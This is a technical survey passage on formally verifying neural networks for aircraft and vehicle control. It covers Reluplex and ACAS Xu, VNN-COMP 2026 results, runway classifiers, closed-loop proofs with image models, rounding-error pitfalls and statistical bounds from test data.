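With $n$ undecided units there may be $2^n$ combinations. The 32 units of the small TaxiNet network allow about 4.3 billion, and 300 units allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. (This is Guy Katz, not the Katz of the TaxiNet proofs.) Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but a method that always found them quickly would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

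One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". VNN-COMP includes a set of 3-SAT problems disguised as networks. Ladner and colleagues report that a formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses becomes a network with $v$ inputs, $c + 2v$ hidden units and two outputs. Units of the following kind give exactly that number, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false:

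- For the clause above, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- For each variable $x$, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up, so requiring it to be zero rules out values such as 0.5.

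Some input makes the network's first output 1 and its second output 0 exactly when the 3-SAT formula can be satisfied. A verifier that could quickly decide whether such an input exists for any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT problem.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Over a small set of inputs, most units of a trained network may never change state, and a verifier needs to split only the others. The difficulty therefore depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that need splitting. SuperSimple settled 43% of the 120 ReluSplitter problems, and the winning tool settled all of them.

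### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

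Developers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points. General-purpose solvers did not help much. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that a network without its activation functions is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve, but each ReLU adds an either/or choice, and as these choices multiply, the search soon becomes too large.

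Reluplex, published in 2017, postpones the choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input during the search. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits on a unit only after five repairs. Guy Katz's team often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds had settled the rest. On eight simple test properties with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight. The best general-purpose solver solved three, and two others solved none.

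Guy Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. These are seven of them, with the total time converted to hours:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 h for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 h |
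| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 h and 3.5 h |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 h |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 h |

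The other three properties also held, each for a single network, and one of those proofs took 50 hours. The 35 counterexamples in the second row showed that the property was badly chosen. They turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

VNN-COMP still uses these ten properties, now as 186 separate problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winner took about two seconds for many of the proofs. Some of this progress comes from hardware, which is much faster than in 2017.

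### Verifiers in 2026

The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It had also won the year before, when eight teams entered (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tool uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool adjusts to get the tightest bound, and the β to a technique for carrying the conditions of each split into the bounds. In the main track of 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%.

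Nearly a third of those problems concern one small type of text classifier, so the results for individual groups are more informative than the overall result. Time limits without an exact published value are averages calculated from each group's total.

| Problem group | Parameters | Inputs | Limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
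| Taxiing controller with an image model | 203,000 | 4 | 900 s | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 209 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

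A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems change only a single pixel. It failed on more than a third of the problems for two transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller. It proved nothing for the traffic-sign networks and found counterexamples in 80% of cases. For the small TaxiNet network, the obstacle to a proof is the lack of a good description of the images, not the network's size, since it has only 32 units and 128 inputs.

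The percentages also depend on how the organisers and participants chose the problems. For the CIFAR-100 group, they left out images that simple relaxation could handle, which makes a tool look weaker than it would on ordinary images. For the transformers, they also removed images with easily found counterexamples. A less prominent tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That may be an advance, but the group's proposers warn that it contains so few counterexamples that it may not expose unsound tools.

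Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, did not take part in 2026, but researchers have used it on a network much closer to a real aircraft.

### An Airbus classifier for objects on the runway

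Airbus collected video from 400 flights for its ATTOL project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used Marabou to check a prototype network trained on this footage. The network classifies a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. It has about 8,000 ReLU units and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

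For each of the 1,145 images, the team asked whether the answer stays the same under three kinds of change. Noise changes every pixel independently by up to $\varepsilon$. A brightness change adds the same number, up to $\beta$ in size, to all pixels. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed mean by a factor between $1 - \gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$. The team encoded brightness as one extra input that feeds into every pixel, so any verifier for ordinary networks can handle it.

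| Change | Images checked | Proved robust | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 1,145 | 839 | 306 |
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 |

The analysis of the other 48 images timed out for noise and brightness, even with limits of more than six hours per question and 80 hours per image. At the lowest noise level, 537 of the 1,097 images are also undecided in the published counts. An image that is robust to a large change is also robust to any smaller change of the same kind, so the team deduced about 60% of the answers without running Marabou.

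Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the network is more robust to changes in brightness and contrast than to noise, since light on an airfield is hard to predict. But the comparison is uneven, because a brightness question has one free number and a noise question has 1,024, one per pixel. The noise patterns up to 0.05 include every brightness change up to 0.05, along with countless patterns that no camera would produce. The noise result shows that bad patterns exist, but gives little indication of how often a sensor would produce one.

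The proofs also do not compensate for the 197 test images that the network got wrong. Airbus does not plan to use this network in a product.

### Bounds on the overlap of boxes

Many perception systems mark an object with a box instead of naming it. One group of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO. The property to prove is that at least one box still has the right label with sufficient confidence after small changes to the image, and α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. A landing system also needs the box to be in the right place, which this property does not cover.

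The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together. Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on this ratio. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box matches it except for its lower edge, which may be up to 2 pixels too high. The shared area and the predicted area are then both between 80 and 100. The combined area equals the predicted area plus 100 minus the shared area, which interval arithmetic bounds between 80 and 120. The resulting lower bound on IoU is 80/120 = 0.67. But the combined area is always 100, because the predicted box lies inside the true one, so the IoU never falls below 0.8.

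A network that meets a threshold of 0.7 could fail the proof for this reason alone. In *Verification for Object Detection*, a study by Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) therefore developed interval bounds specifically for IoU. The new bounds did better than a plain interval version in tests on runway detection during landing approaches and on handwritten digits.

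Even a tight bound on IoU may not show whether the predicted box contains the whole runway. If the predicted box is cut off 2 pixels above the lower edge, its IoU is 0.8, but it may miss both near corners of the runway. A box of area 125 that encloses the whole runway also has an IoU of 0.8. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that estimates of the aircraft's position become unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. It therefore adds a second measure, the shared area divided by the area of the true box, which is 0.8 for the first box and 1 for the second. A requirement for a landing system should set limits on both IoU and this second measure.

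### How small the input sets are

The camera-motion problems in the competition show how narrow a range of conditions a typical proof covers. Each uses a detailed 3D scan of a room, and the task is to check whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example a rotation of 0.00025° or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, a distance that an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers in two microseconds.

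TaxiNet's developers would need ten million proofs of this size to cover 200 m of runway for a single sideways position, heading and lighting condition. Larger input sets leave more units undecided, so the number of splits can grow much faster than the set.

The taxiing problems in the table avoid this by placing an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the image. Verifiers can cover much wider ranges of four numbers than of thousands of pixels, but the proof then applies only to generated images.

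### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

The rounding that can make two training runs differ can also invalidate a proof. An extreme case is the network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 100{,}000{,}000) - 100{,}000{,}000$$

A verifier using exact arithmetic would correctly prove that an input of 1 gives an output of 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic the deployed network would output 0.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found failures in a pretrained network as well. Their method searches for inputs that violate a robustness property that a complete verifier reported as proved. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong answers. They conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in its own calculations and in the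 network's. *No Soundness in the Real World* also notes that rounding depends on the order of operations, so a proof may hold on one computer and fail on another.

Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation if the error exceeded one millionth, but the Reluplex paper states that this does not guarantee soundness. Among current tools, PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to stay sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

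Rounding also makes the competition difficult to judge. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated a property's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it under those rules. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed program. If the output misses its target by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that in such borderline cases nobody can say, independently of the software used, whether a counterexample is valid.

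Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In 2026 the organisers marked as wrong 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate the danger to a user who cares only about proofs. A good score doesn't establish that a tool's method is sound. SobolBox samples the network at many points and reports a property as proved if the most extreme outputs it finds are acceptable. Its developer calls these results unsound, yet it got every answer right on the 60 taxiing problems.

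Engineers can partly protect themselves by proving a stricter limit than they need, for example an error of at most 1.9 m when the requirement allows 2 m. The difference must exceed the largest possible rounding error on the aircraft's computer, which someone has to calculate. Another safeguard is a verifier that writes out its proof step by step so that a much simpler program can check it. A version of Marabou can do this, and the VNN-COMP organisers want to make such proofs compulsory eventually.

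### Correct advice and an unsafe encounter

The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Preventing collisions, the system's purpose, depends on a whole sequence of advice, because each turn changes the geometry that determines the next advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined this closed loop by working backwards from unsafe states to the situations that can lead to them, and found that the networks were unsafe.

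Part of one published encounter shows how this can happen. The advice is "weak right" for nine steps in a row while the distance between the aircraft shrinks by 40%. It then changes to "strong right", and the distance keeps falling over the next two steps. During these twelve steps, the system also switches between several of its 45 networks as the vertical separation runs out and the previous advice changes. A proof about one network in one region of its inputs does not cover the switching or the motion of the aircraft.

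A proof that TaxiNet's estimate stays within 2 m of the true offset protects the aircraft only if that limit was derived from the closed loop. Analyzing the closed loop was easier for ACAS Xu because its inputs are a few distances, angles and speeds, so researchers could write down how each piece of advice changes the next input. For a camera, they would need a formula that computes the next image from the aircraft's new position.

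## Proving the whole loop with a model of the camera

A flight simulator can compute the next image from the aircraft's new position, but only for one position at a time. A closed-loop proof has to cover every state the aircraft might be in, so it needs bounds on the images from a whole range of positions. Researchers therefore replace the camera with an image model, a function from vehicle state to image that a verifier can analyse.

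They have tried four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | How engineers obtain it | What varies between images of the same state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative network | Train it against a second network that tries to spot its fakes | Random inputs without physical meaning | It may draw impossible images and miss possible ones |
| Geometric camera model | Calculate where each object appears in the picture | The position of camera and objects | Every object needs a known shape and appearance |
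| Abstraction of camera and network together | Fit a simple formula from true state to command, with an error margin | The error margin | The margin must cover every image |
| World model | Train it to reproduce recorded images | Nothing, or a named condition such as the sun's height | It leaves out conditions that nobody named |

Hsieh and colleagues replaced LaneNet with a perception contract that abstracts the camera and network together. One closed-loop proof for TaxiNet used a generative network.

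### From 10,000 images to a map of safe cells

Katz and colleagues started with 10,000 simulated images, taken up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30° off its direction, and reduced them to the 8-by-16-pixel format. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, draws images, and another tries to tell them from recorded ones. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, along with two random numbers called latent inputs. These are meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
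2. They trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the generator, because most verifiers can't handle the original's layers.
3. They joined this network to the perception network. The joined network takes four numbers instead of an image and outputs the two estimates.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47°.
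5. For each cell, they used branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell and any latent inputs can produce.
6. They put these limits into the equations of motion and listed every cell the aircraft could reach next.

Suppose step 5 gives steering angles from −2.3° to −1.1° for the cell with offsets from 2.06 to 2.23 m and headings from 0° to 0.47°. One second later, the heading is between −2.30° and −0.63° and the offset is between 1.97 and 2.23 m. These ranges form a box that overlaps eight cells, so the analysis records eight possible successors.

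To find the safe cells, the program marks every cell more than 10 m from the centreline as a failure. It then marks every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats this until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. The result for a marked cell is inconclusive, because its successors may include cells that the aircraft can't reach.

The proof succeeded for every offset on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. The inconclusive cells lie near the runway's edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. Katz and colleagues also followed the set of possible states forwards in time, starting from all offsets on the runway and headings within 10°. After 16 seconds the set had shrunk to a small region around the centre that the aircraft can't leave. Neither result proves Boeing's 1.5 m requirement.

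The choice of generator matters a great deal. In another attempt at step 2, the simplified network drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on it would have been valid only for a runway on which the camera never sees a dash. The generator the researchers kept often drew flawed pictures when a latent input was close to −1 or 1, so they restricted both inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8. This is sensible, but it means they chose which images the proof had to cover.

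### How the bounds widen from step to step

The eight successor cells in the example include states that the aircraft can't reach, for two reasons. First, the box combines the largest heading, 0.47°, with the weakest steering, −1.1°, although the network may steer that weakly only at smaller headings. Second, the analysis replaces the box with eight whole cells, which cover nearly 50% more area, and starts the next step from all of them. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call these the one-step error and the multi-step error. Both errors carry into the next step, so the computed set of possible states can keep growing even while the real aircraft converges on the centreline.

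Their remedy for the one-step error is composition, which analyses the image model, the network and the motion together so that each steering angle stays linked to the states that produce it. For the multi-step error they use unrolling. Two turns of the control loop become one large network, and the analysis rounds its result to whole cells only after the second turn. Cai and colleagues reran the TaxiNet proof with each method:

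| | Original method | Composition | Composition, two steps unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one example cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final region | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Taxiing time until the region stops changing | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |
| Computing time, converted to one machine | not given | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

In this rerun, the original method took 22 seconds of taxiing to settle instead of the published 16. Katz and colleagues do not give a computing time, so the 51 hours are only a rough guide to how long such a proof takes to compute. Unrolling two steps multiplied the computing time by 77.

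The original method had already shown that the aircraft stays on the runway, so the extra precision wasn't needed there. It matters when the margin is smaller. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step version could prove that an aircraft starting within 9 m of the centreline stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method failed and both new versions succeeded.

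### Emergency braking at 20 images a second

Cai and colleagues also built the emergency-braking benchmark, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The benchmark covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into a 100 × 100 grid of cells measuring 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A GAN with four latent inputs generates the 32 × 32 pixel camera image.

With composition alone, they could not prove a single cell safe, not even for a car almost 60 m away and barely moving, because the analysis rounds to whole cells. At 0.3 m/s the car moves 1.5 cm between two commands, which is enough to touch the next cell. The analysis must then allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, including its far end, 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. Without braking, the car loses only about 0.13 m/s per step, so it could also still be in the slowest row of cells. After 100 steps, or five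 seconds, the analysis therefore cannot rule out that the car has covered the whole 60 m and crashed.

Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669. Less frequent commands helped even more, because the car moves further between roundings:

| Commands per second | Cells with a crash in simulation | Cells proved safe, three steps unrolled | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
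| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

The slower controllers crash from slightly more cells than the faster ones, but the proof covers more than twice as many cells for them. Choosing the control rate to make the proof easier would therefore produce a slightly worse car.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, went to the opposite extreme and let TaxiNet's steering respond continuously. Following each command separately is then impossible. In each cell they replaced the image model, the network and the steering law with a single linear formula,

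$$\phi = a\,p + b\,\theta + c \pm u$$

where $u$ is the largest difference between the formula and the joined networks. Standard tools for differential equations can handle this. But the formula must hold everywhere the aircraft might go during a time step, which nobody knows before the calculation. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore guess the region from simulated paths, enlarge it somewhat and run the calculation. If the possible states leave the region, they enlarge it again. A verifier should then confirm $u$, but current verifiers struggled with the checks this required. The formula also approximates the GAN's pictures, so it brings the proof no closer to the real camera.

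### Camera geometry in place of training

Part of the camera does have a formula. In a simple camera that points straight ahead, an object at distance $Z$ ahead and $X$ to the side appears

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels from the middle of the picture, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 100$, a dash of the centreline 20 m ahead and 2 m to the side appears 10 pixels from the middle. If the offset can be anything from 1.9 to 2.1 m, the dash lies between 9.5 and 10.5 pixels. A range of positions thus gives a range of pictures without any training data.

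The NNLander-VeriF framework (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies this idea to an aircraft that lands using a camera. According to Estornell and colleagues, it derives exact constraints on the image from a continuous range of camera positions, but the only change it allows is a rotation combined with a shift.

In Estornell and colleagues' own method, engineers divide the scene into objects and specify how each one moves with the vehicle's state. A program computes bounds for every pixel of each object, layers the objects into one picture and passes the resulting bounds to the controller. They tested the method on three standard control exercises (a cart balancing a pole, a pendulum and an arm with two joints) with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the picture took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm.

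The results were useful for several time steps, but then the bounds became loose, especially for the arm's second joint. The method starts each step from the bounds of the previous one, so it has the same multi-step error as the proofs with cells. Estornell and colleagues expect unrolling or branch and bound to help.

For a runway, the geometry would place the edges and dashes correctly, but someone would have to add the colour of worn paint and the glare on wet asphalt as further objects with known appearance. The exercises avoid this problem because their scenes are simple drawings.

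### World models with and without variation

In robotics, a world model usually predicts what a machine will observe next. In the two studies considered here, the equations of motion give the next state, and the learned part only generates the camera image for that state.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent inputs, so their model generates one image for each state. They argue that latent inputs have no physical meaning, so the verifier covers many images that the camera would never take. They also trained the model to be most accurate in the parts of the image that influence the controller, and penalised it whenever the controller gave different commands for the generated and recorded images.

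On four simulated tasks, bounds on how well the vehicle met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, and the generated images were closer to the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues also measured where the remaining over-approximation came from. Some came from the equations of motion, but the image model and controller caused 67% to 78% of it on average. For the largest starting regions, their share reached 96% on one task.

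They therefore split cells differently. Halving a cell along its widest side may do little to narrow the range of pictures. For each side, their program simulates the vehicle from the centre of each half and compares the two series of commands. It then splits the cell along the side for which the commands differ most. For the cart with the pole, whose state has four variables, this left 8% of the starting region undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when the program halved every side. In a braking task with four variables, 56% remained undecided. That task is separate from Cai and colleagues' benchmark and covers only two seconds, starting 6 to 8 m from the obstacle.

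Some of the narrowness comes from using a model that generates only one image per state. Such a model can't show the same runway at both noon and dusk, and this variation is much of what makes camera-based control hard to verify. Akinwande and colleagues raise this objection, and their stochastic world model restores the variation by adding physical quantities as inputs. For colour images of the braking scene, the only such input is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. The vehicle's state determines the geometry of the image, and the sun's height changes its brightness and contrast.

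They compared their models with the older GANs by structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images:

| Task | Image model | Parameters | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.849 |
| TaxiNet | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey images | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey images | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour images | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.489 |
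| Braking, colour images | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 |

The advantage is modest for the runway, although the GAN's training data included the test images. It is large for the road, where the GANs reproduced the average brightness but lost most of the scene's structure.

### How far the braking proof goes

Akinwande and colleagues also completed the grey version of the braking benchmark at 20 commands a second. For each cell, their program first tries thousands of random starting points and latent inputs to find a crash. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the car's possible states forwards in time, splitting the cell where the bounds are too loose. If the cell is still undecided, it unrolls several steps and finally works backwards from a collision to show that no state the car can reach leads to one.

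The analysis classified every cell, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 with at least one starting point that leads to a crash. The backward analysis settled 3,774 of the safe cells. Unrolling, which had been essential for Cai and colleagues, settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues have not found out why. The whole calculation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They compare this with 374 hours for the earlier study, but that study's appendix gives the figure for the easier version with 10 commands a second.

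Roughly nine in ten of the 3,464 failing cells are in states where no controller could avoid a crash. The strongest braking in the benchmark is 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at speed $v$ needs at least $v^2/15.86$ metres to stop. This makes a crash unavoidable in about 31% of the state space.

For colour images with the new world model, 4,677 cells so far are safe, 3,498 have a crash and 1,825 are undecided, nearly all of which the program has yet to analyse. This has taken 550 hours, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full set will take about 3,600. To get this far, they had to replace the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention (the mechanism behind transformers), with a simpler convolutional one. In trials of about 10 hours each, they proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network was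 more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the simpler one.

The complete proof uses the GAN with a similarity of 0.449, the lowest in the table, while the proof with the much better image model is unfinished. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors.

The latent inputs may take new values at every step, so the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. The safety proofs still hold, because they cover steady sunlight as well. But some of the crashes might happen only when the sun's position jumps between steps.

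### The image model and the real camera

If a runway has a patch of fresh tar that the image model never draws, none of these proofs covers it. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees apply only to the model. They also trained the models on pictures from simulators, so the models approximate simulated images, which themselves only approximate what a real camera would capture.

One reply is to test how faithful the pictures are. For every training image, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance to the closest picture their generator can draw, where a distance of 1 equals turning one black pixel white. This exposed the network that drew only gaps. However, the test used images from the same 200 m of simulated runway as the generator's training data, so it can't reveal what was missing from that data. Akinwande and colleagues used a harder test, with images held back from their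 model's training, but those images came from the same simulators as the training images. Both tests measure differences in pixels, and a small difference in pixels can still cause a large difference in steering, as the noise results for Airbus's runway classifier suggest.

Comparing commands and paths is more relevant. On three of Geng and colleagues' tasks, the paths with generated and recorded images differed by less than 1% of the range of states, and on the braking task by 4.5%. But these are averages over 20 starting points, while a proof concerns the worst case. The result is also specific to one controller, because the training rewarded the image model for reproducing that controller's commands. When Geng and colleagues gave this part of the training too much weight, the images became up to 11 times less accurate while the paths still matched. Anyone who retrains the controller would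 have to check the image model again and perhaps retrain it too.

Physical inputs solve a different problem by letting a reviewer trace a proof to an operational design domain. This is possible for a proof that covers "sun between 0° and 90° above the horizon", but not for one that covers "latent inputs between −0.8 and 0.8". The reviewer can then see when the domain includes rain and the proof does not. But the model can still produce a wrong image from a correctly labelled input, and Akinwande and colleagues have not formally linked their model to a camera.

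The most promising repair is to bound the mismatch and include it in the proof. Katz and colleagues suggest adding pixel noise to the generated images, which would cover every real image close enough to a generated one. This would add as many as 128 inputs to a network that now has four. Geng and colleagues propose a statistical bound on how far the real and modelled paths can drift apart. If that bound were 0.5 m, engineers could prove that the modelled aircraft stays within 9.5 m of the centreline, instead of 10 m, to allow for this drift. Both groups left these ideas for future work.

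TaxiNet's proof already contains some allowance of this kind. Its last step uses only the range of steering angles for each cell and assumes that any angle in the range can occur anywhere in the cell. The conclusion therefore also holds for a real camera if the real steering angles stay within those ranges, even if the pictures look nothing like the generated ones. Engineers could also allow for a further error of 0.2 m in the estimated offset by widening each range by 0.15° at both ends and repeating the calculation. The tighter method of Cai and colleagues provides less allowance because it removes combinations of state and steering angle that the image model rules out but a real camera might produce.

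The ranges then serve as a perception contract that engineers can check against photographs from a real runway. For each photograph, they use the aircraft's true position and heading to find the cell, then check whether the network's steering angle lies within that cell's range. A single angle outside its range shows that the proof does not cover the real aircraft there. If every angle lies inside, they still have to estimate how likely the next photograph is to be an exception.

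## What test data can establish about perception error

If an engineer checks 3,000 runway photographs against a perception contract and finds no exceptions, the result limits how common exceptions can be, because some would probably have turned up if they were common. It does not show that exceptions never happen. The engineer can reason this way without an image model or access to the network's weights, and the reasoning works as well for a network with two million weights as for one with 750.

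### The zero-failure rule

Call an image a failure if the network's error on it exceeds the contract, and let $p$ be the unknown share of failures among all images the aircraft might meet. One randomly chosen image passes with probability $1-p$. If the choices are independent, $n$ images all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

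$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The last two rates in the table are the limits for runway detection and pitch angle in Durand and colleagues' landing example. A simulator can run 30,000 approaches. Three billion trials are not feasible with real aircraft, since even 20-second taxi runs would take 1,900 years in total.

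A test can continue after a failure, but the engineer then needs more trials to support the same claim. With one failure, it takes about 4,740 trials to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Retraining the network to remove the failure doesn't avoid further testing, because the trial count for the new weights starts at zero.

### Frames and runs

The bound that test data can place on a failure rate depends on the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of video frames. Suppose 30 taxi runs supply 100 frames each and the network fails on none of the 3,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be just under 0.1%. But the sun angle, runway surface and state of the camera lens stay the same during a run, and glare that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. In the extreme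 case, all the frames of a run pass or fail together, so the engineer has only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%.

The right figure lies in between, depending on how similar the errors within a run are. A cautious engineer counts runs instead of frames, and counts a run as failed if any of its frames fails. The claim is then about runs, which also better suits a requirement on the aircraft's path.

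In a simulator, engineers can make runs independent by drawing every random quantity afresh for each run. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that verifies networks by sampling, does this for the TaxiNet loop. The simulated aircraft starts 5 m off the centreline with a heading error of 10° and taxis 100 m while random noise disturbs every pixel. SAVER used 126 runs to try to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the aircraft meets a limit on its final position with probability 0.9. The zero-failure rule would need only 66 runs, but SAVER also calculates from its runs how far the limit must be relaxed for the claim to hold, and in this test the limit did have to be relaxed. The runs differed only in their pixel noise, so adding more would provide no evidence about other starting positions or about dusk.

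### Conformal prediction

With the zero-failure rule, an engineer chooses an error limit and bounds how often the network exceeds it. Conformal prediction reverses this: the engineer chooses an acceptable frequency and calculates the error limit. For TaxiNet's offset estimate, it works like this:

1. Set aside a calibration set of $n$ labelled images that played no part in training, say 999.
2. Compute an error score for each image, here the distance between the estimated and true offsets.
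3. Choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. For $\alpha = 0.05$ this is position 950. Call this score, a quantile, $q$.
4. For each new image, report the estimate plus or minus $q$.

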